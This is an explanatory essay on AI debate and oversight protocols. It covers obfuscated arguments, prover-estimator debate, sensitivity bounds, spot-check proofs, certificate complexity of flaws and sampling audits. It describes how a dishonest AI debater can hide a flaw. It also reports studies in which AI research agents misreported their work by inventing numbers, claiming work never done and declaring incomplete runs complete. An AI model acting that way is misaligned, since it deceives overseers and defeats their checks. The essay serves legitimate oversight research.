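None of this applies when the challenger knows where the flaw is. An argument with a million steps is no harder to refute than one with ten if the challenger can name the false step and the judge can recognize that it is false. The engineer loses only if all she knows from experience is that systems like this tend to fail. If she remembers that they failed because their modules used different units, she can look up the unit each module uses and show the judge the mismatch.

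The problem hardly affects the novel. Once the challenger has noticed the husband's two dates of death, the length of the defender's case makes no difference. If neither debater has noticed them, the challenger can still read the whole book, write down the date of every event in one pass and look for clashes. This is tedious but feasible, unlike factoring RSA-2048.

Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to build in many subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* noted that such an argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors, but in other subjects a liar who tries it may soon contradict themselves. A reply suggested that weaker versions are common whenever someone asks for the best of something, such as a plan. The defender offers the best plan found so far, knowing that more work would probably turn up a better one.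 A challenger with more time could win by finding it.

The clinic plan is the most vulnerable of the three examples. Suppose both debaters know from other clinics that this one will cost about $10.4 million, but have only rough estimates for any group of steps. Barnes and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can play a halving game using only such estimates. The defender, who claims a total of $10.0 million, estimates the cost of each half and subtracts $200,000 from each. The challenger can't tell which half is further from the truth, and picks one at random. At the next halving the defender subtracts $100,000 from each estimate, and by the tenth the amount is too small for anyone to notice. If the real overrun comes from eight steps that will cost far more than anyone would guess, each random choice excludes about half of those still under debate. The debate ends at one of the eight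 about once in 128 times.

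## The view that debate works when claims tolerate some errors

A challenger who chose at random reached one of the clinic's eight underpriced steps in about one debate in 128. Suppose instead that the defender had priced the plan at $9 million, $1 million under budget, and that no step could cost more than $4,000 above its stated price. The plan could then go over budget only if at least 250 of its 1,024 steps were underpriced. A challenger who chose at random would find one of them in about one debate in four.

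Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, build on the idea that when a conclusion tolerates some errors, the defender cannot confine the flaw to one spot that nobody can find.

### Prover-estimator debate

Under earlier rules, the challenger had to name a false claim. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, the challenger only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. (They call the defender the prover and the challenger the estimator.) A debate goes like this:

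1. The defender says whether the conclusion is true, and the challenger gives a probability that it is.
2. The defender says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the conclusion into subclaims.
3. The challenger gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A rule that both sides accepted in advance turns these into a new probability for the conclusion. The defender gains points if the new figure differs from the old one in the direction the defender predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
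5. The defender picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the new probability.

For example, suppose the challenger gives a conclusion a 70 percent probability and the defender says that is too high. If the challenger's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 40 percent, the defender gains 0.3 points, multiplied by the weight of the round. Later rounds have larger weights, so an honest defender may lose points while the challenger bluffs but wins back more when the challenger, or the judge at the end, gives a true answer.

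Under these rules, a dishonest defender gains nothing from a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose a conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. The challenger says that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true and that exactly one is false, so the conclusion correctly gets a probability of zero. The defender then picks a subclaim for the judge to settle and says that 90 percent is too low. This gains the defender 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, for an average gain of zero.

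A dishonest challenger can use the same probabilities against an honest defender. If all ten subclaims are true, the challenger can say that each is 90 percent likely and that one must be false. The challenger is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim, so the defender can gain only 0.1 points by exposing the error, or 0.001 points if there are 1,000 subclaims.

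To protect honest defenders, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the defender can find a *stable* way to split the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a challenger who denies the claim outright must be wrong about at least one study by at least 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. The 2025 preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

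The corrected theorem has two parts. An honest defender who has a stable split and can answer every subclaim is guaranteed a minimum expected score, whatever the challenger does. Against any dishonest defender, some challenger with moderately more computing power can keep the defender's expected score below that minimum. Only the first part requires stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest defender lose the debate but doesn't help a dishonest one.

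The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relied on this difference in its 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. If a question has no stable argument, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not useful. One claim in the sketch is that, for most tasks, small errors would not change the outcome of the full debate. UK AISI left the evidence for this claim blank because it was not yet sure how to support it.

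The second part of the theorem shows that a good challenger exists, but the construction in the proof needs the correct answers at every step, so training would have to find a good challenger some other way. The challenger's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the defender can use only a few in each split.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models of one to eight billion parameters, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. In a sample debate, it gave every subclaim a probability near 50 percent, even though it could read the passage, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training rewards in practice, and don't consider the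 theory refuted. They also call the failure structural and not a result of scale, but their experiment is weak evidence for that because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and nobody tried to hide a flaw. The experiment also doesn't really test the theory, since the prover could not split claims sensibly.

### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 of 99

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that does not use the challenger's probabilities. The defender splits the conclusion into subclaims and says whether each is true. If these answers don't support the conclusion, the defender loses at once. The defender also loses if the challenger shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim, which the defender must split in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim,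 and the defender wins if the judge agrees with the defender's answer.

Their main example is the research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them qualify. If the majority does not exist, at most 49 papers qualify, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of catching a lie. Li and colleagues get exactly one in four by working with fractions:

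(2/3 − 1/2) ÷ 2/3 = 1/4.

After ten independent picks, the chance of having missed every false one is less than 6 percent.

If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, the challenger would have to check all 50 to be certain. The new protocol lets the challenger object instead that the argument is too sensitive to errors. The defender then loses even if all 50 papers are sound, which gives the defender a reason to look for stronger evidence before the debate.

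The challenger doesn't need to know anything about the papers, including which ones are bad, and only needs to understand how a majority works. Hiding the flaw from the challenger achieves nothing, because the challenger would pick at random anyway.

The guarantee is also stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. On every question, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions, and only against a challenger who has adapted to that particular defender. Li and colleagues expect this stronger guarantee to make training more stable, though they have not trained any models with the protocol.

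### How sensitivity sets the cost

A majority vote treats all papers alike, but many arguments depend more on some claims than on others. To cover such arguments, Li and colleagues use *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from query complexity, the study of how many questions a procedure must ask to work out an answer. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the defender's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The challenger gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total that meets this condition:

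*ρ* = min Σ *tᵢ*, where Σ *tᵢ* over every sensitive block ≥ 1.

The challenger then picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. If the defender's conclusion is false, correcting every subclaim the defender answered wrongly would reverse it, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the challenger picks a wrongly answered one with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

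If the defender says that 66 of the 99 papers qualify, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the defender says that 50 qualify, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If, in the case of 66, accepting the assumption also requires a separate claim that the agent's data are of the right kind, that claim gets a weight of 1 and ρ rises to about 4.9. The challenger should then check the data about one time in five and a random paper the rest of the time.

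This is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

If the defender splits a false claim *d* times, the debate ends at a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. On average, the lie comes to light at least once in every *ρᵈ* debates. If each split has *q* subclaims, checking everything would take *qᵈ* verdicts from the judge. For three levels of 99 subclaims each, the figures are:

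| At every level, the conclusion holds if | *ρ* | Debates needed to catch one lie on average, *ρ*³ | Verdicts needed to check everything, *q*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a majority of the subclaims are true, and the defender says two thirds are | 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| a majority are true, and the defender says 50 are | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| all 99 are true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |

In the first row, 192 debates would catch the lie with about 95 percent probability. This large saving depends on the argument being shallow as well as tolerant of errors. With ρ still at 4, an argument ten levels deep would need about a million debates. The halving game for the clinic's budget saves nothing when the challenger picks blindly. Both subtotals must be right, so ρ is 2, and ten halvings require 1,024 debates to check 1,024 steps.

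Li and colleagues prove that no protocol treating human judgment as a black box can do much better. Even a checker who sees the complete tree of claims and has an honest challenger's help needs at least (1 − 2*δ*)*ρᵈ* human verdicts to be right with probability 1 − *δ*. In the first row of the table, a checker who accepts a 10 percent risk of error needs at least 52 verdicts.

The proof assumes that each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the questions at the bottom are all different. It also treats human judgment as a black box, because if people's verdicts followed a known mathematical pattern, one might be able to infer many verdicts from a few. Mathematicians have used such patterns to build much stronger proof systems for ordinary computations, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could be done for human judgment.

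The black-box assumption also rules out a challenger who already knows something about the answers. If the challenger remembers that a journal retracted one of the 50 papers, a single verdict settles the debate. The lower bound is therefore a limit on blind search. It explains why a protocol that must work without such knowledge has to reject sensitive arguments, but it doesn't show that debate fails on all of them.

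### Spot checks with a single prover

The challenger in this protocol calculates some weights and draws a random number. A judge with a computer could do the same, so a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop protocols without one. They consider it unrealistic to assume that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful.

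Their work extends *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, the verifier reads only a small part of the input. It must accept valid inputs, but it has to reject an invalid one only if at least a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make it valid. The verifier may therefore accept an input with a few bad entries.

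This would be a serious weakness if a few bad entries could change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-*robust*, so that its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers it relies on are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the full computation and lists every question it puts to human judgment, with the answer.
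2. The prover sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. This is a commitment, because the prover can't change an entry later without the change showing.
3. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to the claimed conclusion.
4. The verifier chooses 2/*ε* entries at random, the prover reveals them, and a person checks the answers.

If the conclusion would still hold with 1 percent of the answers wrong, a person checks 200 random answers, whether the list has ten thousand or ten million. When more than 1 percent are wrong, the 200 checks find no error at most 13.5 percent of the time, and repeating the procedure reduces that risk. As in the protocol of Li and colleagues, nobody needs to know where the errors are.

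The protocol needs a precise description of the computation before it starts, but Li and colleagues let the defender write the subclaims during the debate. This suits a novel or a plan better, because nobody has a program that can determine whether a novel is good from human judgments about its chapters.

The method also requires robustness. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-prover protocols cannot handle every computation that relies on outside judgments. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues open with the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Read literally, that requirement tolerates no errors, so the spot-checking protocol would not apply. Another of their protocols does not require robustness, but it works only if the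 source of the answers can be represented by a fairly simple polynomial. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

### When every part has to be correct

The claim that every part of an artifact is correct has a sensitivity, ρ, equal to the number of parts. If the defender of a 40-chapter novel claims that it contains no contradictions and splits this claim into one subclaim for each pair of chapters, ρ is 780. The drone's codebase is free of unit errors only if its modules agree everywhere they exchange a number. Computer security and mathematical proof have the same structure, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and one invalid step can ruin a proof. The theory therefore seems not to cover many of the global flaws that people most want to find.

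Barnes raised this objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She wrote that arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be right, are "out". She also said that the protocol does not solve the physics and prime-factor examples she and Christiano had used to describe obfuscated arguments. She thought the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious that problem is, and Irving agreed. The hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, because a protocol can easily be safe if it rejects both.

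Li and colleagues reply that the restriction is natural. When every step in an argument relies on fuzzy human judgment, they say, people should be very suspicious if a single piece of evidence could overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point and suggest handling exact claims separately. Debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate the rest.

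The reply gives a convincing reason not to trust such arguments. Small doubts about each part add up, as with the 30 claims in Barnes and Christiano's honest argument, so a verdict that every part is sound would be doubtful even if both debaters were honest. The suggestion about Lean also helps with some flaws. Once programmers have recorded the unit of every number, software can compare the units wherever two modules meet, without relying on human judgment.

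But the reply doesn't help anyone find a flaw. One mismatch will make the drone misread its altitude, however much people distrust arguments that depend on every module. When a protocol rejects the defender's argument, the judge learns that the argument was fragile, but it would be just as fragile if the codebase were perfect. A company deciding whether to release the software still doesn't know whether it is safe.

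Asking for more opinions is not enough to make the claim robust. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose an artifact has 1,000 parts and five people judge each one. Three wrong verdicts about the same part can change the conclusion, so the claim tolerates only two errors in 5,000 verdicts. The formula 2/*ε* then gives 5,000 checks, as many as there are verdicts. The extra opinions make the majority verdict on each part more reliable, but one defective part still makes the whole artifact defective.

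A more promising approach is to support the conclusion with independent pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that the 2025 version of their theory could produce stable arguments whenever enough independent pieces of evidence supported the truth. They don't know how often such evidence exists in practice, or whether a judge could tell that it is independent. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence. For a pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the defender supply many tests, which together can show that the code probably works even if the challenger doubts each one. Such tests are good evidence that the code works in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it is secure, because an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tested.

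A defender can also redesign the artifact so that a more tolerant claim is true. Suppose attackers can reach a hospital's records only by getting through three separate layers of protection. The defender then has to show only that at least one layer holds. If the defender says that each layer holds but the records are exposed, all three statements are false, so the challenger catches a lie by picking any of them, and ρ is 1. But in the next round the defender must argue that the chosen layer has no holes, and that claim may again depend on every part of the layer being correct.

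## Which whole-artifact flaws can be shown with a few passages

Li and colleagues designed their protocol for a challenger who does not know where the flaw is. A challenger who has already found it must still show it to a judge who will read only a few passages. No single passage shows a global flaw, so whether a few are enough depends on the size of the smallest witness, meaning the smallest set of passages that together show the flaw. That witness is two sentences for some flaws and the entire artifact for others.

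### Certificate complexity

Suppose an artifact *x* has *n* items, each of which is a yes or a no, and that *f* is some yes-or-no property of the whole. A *certificate* is a set of items that settles whether the artifact has the property, whatever the other items are. In symbols, a set of positions *S* is a certificate for *x* if

*f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* that agrees with *x* on *S*.

Buhrman and de Wolf (2000), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, define the *certificate complexity* of *f* as the size of the smallest certificate for whichever artifact is hardest to certify. They also count separately for artifacts that have the property and artifacts that lack it:

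| Property of *n* items | Items needed to prove it | Items needed to disprove it | With 99 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is a yes | 1 | *n* | 1 and 99 |
| A majority are yeses (*n* odd) | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 | 50 and 50 |
| The number of yeses is odd (parity) | *n* | *n* | 99 and 99 |

Callard, Romashchenko and Terrier (2026), in *Recognizable Picture Languages*, illustrate majority with seven items, of which four are yeses, one is a no and two are unknown. Those four yeses prove a majority, whatever the other three items are. Parity, which is whether the number of yeses is odd or even, depends on every item, because changing any one of them changes the answer. Kopparty, Cai and Langley (2020), in *Lecture 3*, point out that if changing one item alone would change the answer, that item must be in every certificate, meaning every set of items that is enough to prove the answer.

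These sizes are for proofs, but good evidence can be much smaller, as when the challenger checked a few of the 99 papers at random.

Kopparty and colleagues also show that a reader without debaters can always settle the question by reading no more items than the product of the two certificate sizes. If ten items were always enough for a proof or disproof, a reader who chose well would need to read at most 100, even in an artifact of a million items. If the reader might have to read all million, a proof or disproof must sometimes take at least 1,000 items. So when a judge most needs help, one of the debaters may be unable to prove a true claim with a few passages.

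### Contradictions and broken rules

For the novel in which a husband dies in both 1911 and 1913, the challenger needs to quote only two passages, however long the book is. Some contradictions require a few more. If Anna is older than Ben in chapter 2, Ben is older than Clara in chapter 11, and Clara is older than Anna in chapter 20, any two of these passages are consistent, so the challenger must quote all three.

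Proving that there is no contradiction is much harder than proving that there is one. Callard and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in a problem where two people each hold a string of bits. A referee who knows both strings can prove that they differ by announcing one position and the bit that one person has there. For strings of a million bits, this proof takes 21 bits, while proving that the strings are identical takes a million.

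A pointer can also save a great deal of searching. Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020), in *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms*, discuss a property for which a checker with a short hint has to read only a fixed number of places in a string. Without the hint, the number of places grows almost as fast as the string. (In both cases, the checker may accept a string that narrowly fails to have the property.)

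A certificate must hold whatever the rest of the book contains, so the two dates in the novel do not quite qualify. Chapter 36 might explain the discrepancy by revealing that the widow buried a stranger in 1911. The challenger is therefore also claiming, in effect, that nothing elsewhere in the book explains it. If chapter 36 does, the defender can refute that claim by quoting the chapter.

Other flaws break a rule through a sequence of events. Suppose an online shop's software must never ship goods that nobody has paid for. One module takes the customer's payment and marks the order "paid". Another lets the customer add items to an order that hasn't shipped yet, and updates the total without changing the mark. A third ships every order marked "paid". Each module looks reasonable, but a customer who pays for a pencil and then adds a television gets the television free. The three passages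 show the flaw when read in this sequence. The sequence matters because the shop would charge the right amount if the customer added the television before paying.

The size of this witness depends on the length of the path through the code, so it stays at three passages even if the codebase has a million lines. A path through 50 functions would take 50 passages, unless the debaters narrowed it by repeated halving, as they did with the drone's simulated flight. The challenger must also show that the program can follow the path. If another module cancels the "paid" mark whenever a customer edits an order, the defender can point to it and win. The challenger could prove that the path is possible by running the program on an order that triggers the flaw.

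### When something is missing

The clinic's plan can fail because no step obtains a license to treat patients, even if every step is sensible. Whether the plan covers the license is an "at least one" property, with the plan's 1,024 steps as the items. A defender can prove that the plan covers it by quoting one step, but a challenger has to show all 1,024 to prove that it doesn't. The same is true of a codebase that has no way to handle a declined card, or a novel that never returns to a kidnapped child.

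Quoting a passage can refute a claim that something is missing from an artifact, but can't prove it. It therefore makes sense to let the challenger make the claim without quoting anything, and to ask the defender for a passage that refutes it. If the defender doesn't produce one, that is evidence that none exists.

The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the defender would find the passage if it existed. Suppose the judge initially sees a 50 percent chance that the license step is missing, and a defender would find and quote an existing step with probability *d*. If the defender produces nothing, the probability that the step is missing becomes 1/(2 − *d*). That is about 95 percent if the defender finds existing steps 95 percent of the time, but only 67 percent if the defender finds them half the time.

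When a search is weak, its failure to find a source can be poor evidence of an error. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches an AI research agent's files for the source of each number in the agent's paper. The program is deliberately cautious and confirms a source only when both the number and the surrounding words match. In hand-checked samples, it failed to confirm 126 numbers, but human annotators traced 80 of these to the right result. Treating every unconfirmed number as an error would have been wrong for about 63 percent of them.

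If the defender doesn't quote a passage that answers the charge, the judge can safely infer that none exists only when the defender can search the whole artifact, wants to win, and has room to quote what the search finds. The charge must also be specific enough for the judge to recognize an answer, such as "no step obtains a license" rather than "the novel lacks emotional depth." Finally, the missing thing must be something that would appear in one place if it existed. A novelist may settle the fate of the kidnapped child through hints in six chapters, and a programmer may have a library outside the codebase handle declined cards. An honest defender then has no single passage to quote, a problem that also arose with some of Ought's film reviews.

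A dishonest defender may also quote a passage that only seems to answer the charge. For example, a step called "obtain permits" in a plan might cover the building work but not the treatment of patients. The challenger therefore needs a chance to reply.

When an artifact has to meet many requirements, a judge can check less in a debate than in a written proof. Suppose a plan must meet 100 legal requirements, and any of 100 steps might meet each one. That makes 10,000 combinations of a requirement and a step. Buhrman and de Wolf analyze a function with this structure. Its certificate complexity, the number of items a proof must show, is the square root of the total. Here that is 100 combinations, whether the proof shows that the plan meets every requirement or that it fails one. In a debate, the challenger names one requirement, the defender names the step that meets it, and the judge checks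 only that combination.

When an artifact has a complete list of its contents, two passages can be enough to show that something is missing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, describe an AI agent that planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings each. The script that launched its experiments included them at only one setting. The agent then checked its progress against the script's list and concluded that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although it had never scheduled four of the planned ones. The check alone doesn't reveal the gap, but the list includes every scheduled run, so comparing it with the original plan proves that four are missing. A plan with a full index of its steps would allow the same kind of proof, but most novels have no such index.

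### Totals, and properties in which every part counts

Suppose a publisher advertises a 41-chapter novel as told mostly by the daughter. To prove this false, a challenger has to show 21 chapters with other narrators, or about twice as many if the novel is twice as long. Proving the flaw in the clinic plan required even more evidence, 953 equally priced steps.

A few passages can show that a total is too high when a few items are large. If the land for a clinic costs $6 million and the scanners cost $5 million, those two items prove that the plan exceeds its $10 million budget, because no other step can lower the total. The challenger needs many passages only when the excess is spread across many small items. Even then, the debaters can repeatedly split the items in half and pursue the half whose subtotal they dispute, and random samples can give good evidence about an average.

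Flaws that depend on parity are even harder to show with a few passages. For example, a 40-chapter novel might follow identical twins, Rose and Iris, who can secretly trade names once in any chapter after the first. Rose commits a murder in chapter 1. At the end of the book, a court hangs the woman then called Rose, and the narrator treats this as justice. If the twins have traded names an odd number of times, the court has hanged the wrong one. A reader who knows what happened in all but one of the chapters still can't tell, because one more trade would reverse the answer. Showing the flaw therefore requires every chapter in which the twins could have traded.

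Halving works here too. The defender has to say which twin is called Rose at the end of chapter 20, and the challenger can dispute the account of the chapters before or after that point. Novels and codebases tend to repeat important facts, so cases that depend only on parity are probably rare. For example, if Iris has a scar and the hanged woman doesn't, one late passage can make the full count unnecessary.

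A claim that every part of an artifact is correct is different, because one faulty part is enough to prove it false.

### A better alternative

Some artifacts contain no mistakes but are much worse than they could have been. Suppose a plan for delivering medicine to 30 villages uses a round trip of 900 kilometres. Every road on the route exists and every distance is right. The challenger shows that the route is poor by presenting one that is 700 kilometres long. The judge can confirm this by checking that the shorter route reaches every village and adding up its 31 distances.

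A challenger can prove that a proposed route is not the best one by producing a better route. The better route may be very hard to find, since there are more than 10³² possible round trips, but it is easy to check. A defender has no equally simple way to prove that the proposed route is the best. If the challenger fails to produce a better route, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because even a capable challenger might miss one.

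Alternatives to a clinic plan are harder to judge. If the challenger only suggests building the car park after the cranes leave, so they don't damage it, the judge can compare a few steps and prices. But a proposal for a different building is another plan of perhaps 1,000 steps, and it could have hidden flaws that the debaters would also have to argue about.

### Flaws that only the records show

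If an AI agent computes hundreds of statistics and reports only the most surprising one, its paper won't contain the evidence of that selection. If the agent's logs are complete, a challenger may not have to show every discarded calculation. Suppose the paper reports a result that would arise by chance one time in 20. Among 20 independent comparisons with no real effect, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one such result, so 20 log entries are enough to show that it is unremarkable. For a result with a one in 1,000 chance, the challenger would need about 1,000 entries or a reliable count of them.

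Lee and colleagues studied how often AI-written papers fail to match the work behind them. Ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups, nearly all to their own papers, and stated the conditions each had to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 and had to submit their code and logs with every paper. An AI judge graded each submission four times. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity, meaning the paper was not a trustworthy account of the work.

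In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Many papers had more than one of these defects. A paper failed if it violated any integrity criterion, but 104 would have failed even if they had needed to pass only 90 percent of the criteria. The figures also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another AI model grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6.

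Many of these flaws are contradictions between a passage in the paper and one outside it. One agent reported training a model for 400 epochs, or passes through the data, when the logs showed 320. Another reported results from ten random seeds after running nine. A judge who has both passages can check either charge in a minute, but someone who has only the manuscript sees a plausible number.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-checked a sample and found 53 numbers without proper support, of which 47 were in the agent's files but described something else. In a quantum computing paper, for example, an agent gave 1.57 as a cost multiplier, but the number came from a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Searching the files for each number would have cleared 50 of the 53, so the challenger has to show the judge what the number in the file refers to. The defender can reply by producing a better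 source.

Lee and colleagues did not measure how many of these defects a reader would catch from the manuscripts alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah compared how well an AI auditor detected flawed research by two earlier AI research systems, with and without the logs and code. Both systems sometimes tested their methods on part of the data, or on data they had invented, without mentioning this in their papers. The auditor was right about whether the research was flawed 51 percent of the time when it read only the finished papers, which is no better than chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) gives later figures from Luo and colleagues of 53.7 percent for the papers alone and 81.5 percent with the logs and code. It also cites a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to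 82 percent of fabricated papers.

Two debaters who had only the manuscript would probably do little better than this auditor, because neither could quote the records that contradict it. The judge therefore has to ask for the records as well as the paper. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, includes a review standard under which reviewers compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw data.

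The records may be incomplete too. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files or records. An agent may have computed a number without saving it, so a missing log entry does not prove that the agent invented the number. But Lee and colleagues told the agents in advance that every number must trace to a log entry. Under such a rule, a judge can reject any number the defender cannot trace, and does not have to decide whether the experiment took place.

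### How many pointers each flaw needs

The claim that global flaws need many pointers at once holds for some of these flaws and fails for others:

| Flaw | Smallest witness | Does the judge need many pointers at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Usually two or three passages | No |
| Rule broken along a path | The passages on the path | Only if the path is long |
| Something missing | The whole artifact, unless it has a complete list of contents | For proof, yes; for good evidence, the defender's failure to produce one passage can be enough |
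| Total or average | Often half the items or more | For proof, yes, unless a few items account for most of the total |
| Every part counts | Every relevant part | Yes, unless a later passage reveals the result |
| Better alternative | The alternative | No, but the alternative may be long |
| Evidence outside the artifact | Often one passage and one record | Usually not, if the judge can see the records |

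Where the claim holds, it limits what a challenger can prove by quoting the artifact. But debaters may still be able to settle a dispute over a total, or over whether a count is odd or even, by repeatedly halving the artifact.

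## Using random samples to contest claims about average quality

Suppose an AI system translates 10,000 pages of a parliament's records, and the challenger shows the judge ten pages with mistakes that change the meaning. The translation is excellent if those are the only bad pages, since the error rate is then 0.1 percent, but terrible if half the pages are that bad. A challenger with room for only ten pages might show the judge the same ones in either case. The defender can't prove the translation is good by showing ten good pages, because even a terrible translation has plenty of those.

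The halving game used on the clinic's budget would work for the translation if both debaters knew how many bad pages each half contained, but probably nobody has checked every page. A random sample doesn't require checking them all. If 100 pages are picked at random, rather than by either debater, and ten are bad, that is good evidence that roughly a tenth of the translation is bad.

### How many pages to draw

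If a fraction *r* of the pages are bad, the chance that *n* random pages are all good is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To get this chance down to 5 percent, the judge needs

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*).

*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) uses the same formula for votes. For an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 298.1, so the judge draws 299 pages. If all of them are good, either the error rate is below 1 percent or the sample missed the bad pages by chance, which happens at most one time in 20 when the rate is 1 percent or higher.

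The same sample is nearly useless for finding a rare defect:

| Bad pages among 10,000 | Chance that 299 random pages include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 299 pages is also enough to test for a 1 percent error rate in a million-page archive, but requiring a perfect sample would often reject an honest defender's work. A translation with an error rate of 0.4 percent would fail this test about 70 percent of the time. The judge can be more lenient by allowing one bad page in a sample of 473, which gives the same protection against a 1 percent error rate.

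### An audit of a company's accounts

Financial auditors face the same problem with thousands of transactions. Under *AS 2315*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard for auditors of US public companies, an auditor first decides how much error an account can contain without making the company's financial statements misleading (the tolerable error). The auditor checks every item whose error alone could exceed that amount and samples the rest. If a sample of 50 from 1,000 items contains $3,000 of overstatements, the auditor multiplies by 20 and estimates $60,000 in total. If the tolerable error was $50,000, the account has a serious problem.

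Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, designed an audit that continues only until the estimate is precise enough. The aim is to estimate what fraction of the company's reported money is misstated. It works like this:

1. The auditor chooses how precise the estimate must be, such as a range 2 percentage points wide, and an acceptable risk that the range is wrong, such as 5 percent.
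2. A computer draws a transaction at random, giving larger transactions a greater chance.
3. A person examines the documents and works out how much of the reported value is wrong. A sale recorded at $1,000 that really brought in $800 is misstated by 20 percent.
4. The computer updates the range of plausible values for the misstated fraction.
5. If the range is narrow enough, the audit stops. Otherwise, the computer draws another transaction.

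To update the range, the computer plays an imaginary betting game against each possible value. It starts with $1 and places bets that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game where the player can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent, so the computer rules out any value against which its balance has reached $20. Because the 5 percent limit applies to the whole game, the auditor can look at the range after every draw and stop at any time. With an ordinary confidence interval, checking repeatedly and stopping when the result is convenient would raise the risk of error.

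An auditor who wanted certainty would have to check transactions from the largest down until the unchecked ones made up less than 2 percent of the money. With 1,000 equal transactions, that would mean checking about 980.

Shekhar and colleagues also let an AI system predict which transactions are misstated. The audit can then sample suspicious items more often, and it corrects for this by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. Accurate predictions shorten the audit, and bad ones don't invalidate the result. In a debate, a challenger's suspicions could guide the sampling in the same way.

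### An audit of an election

An election result is also an aggregate claim. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) showed that auditors can check the results of many voting systems by testing whether the averages of certain lists are above one half.

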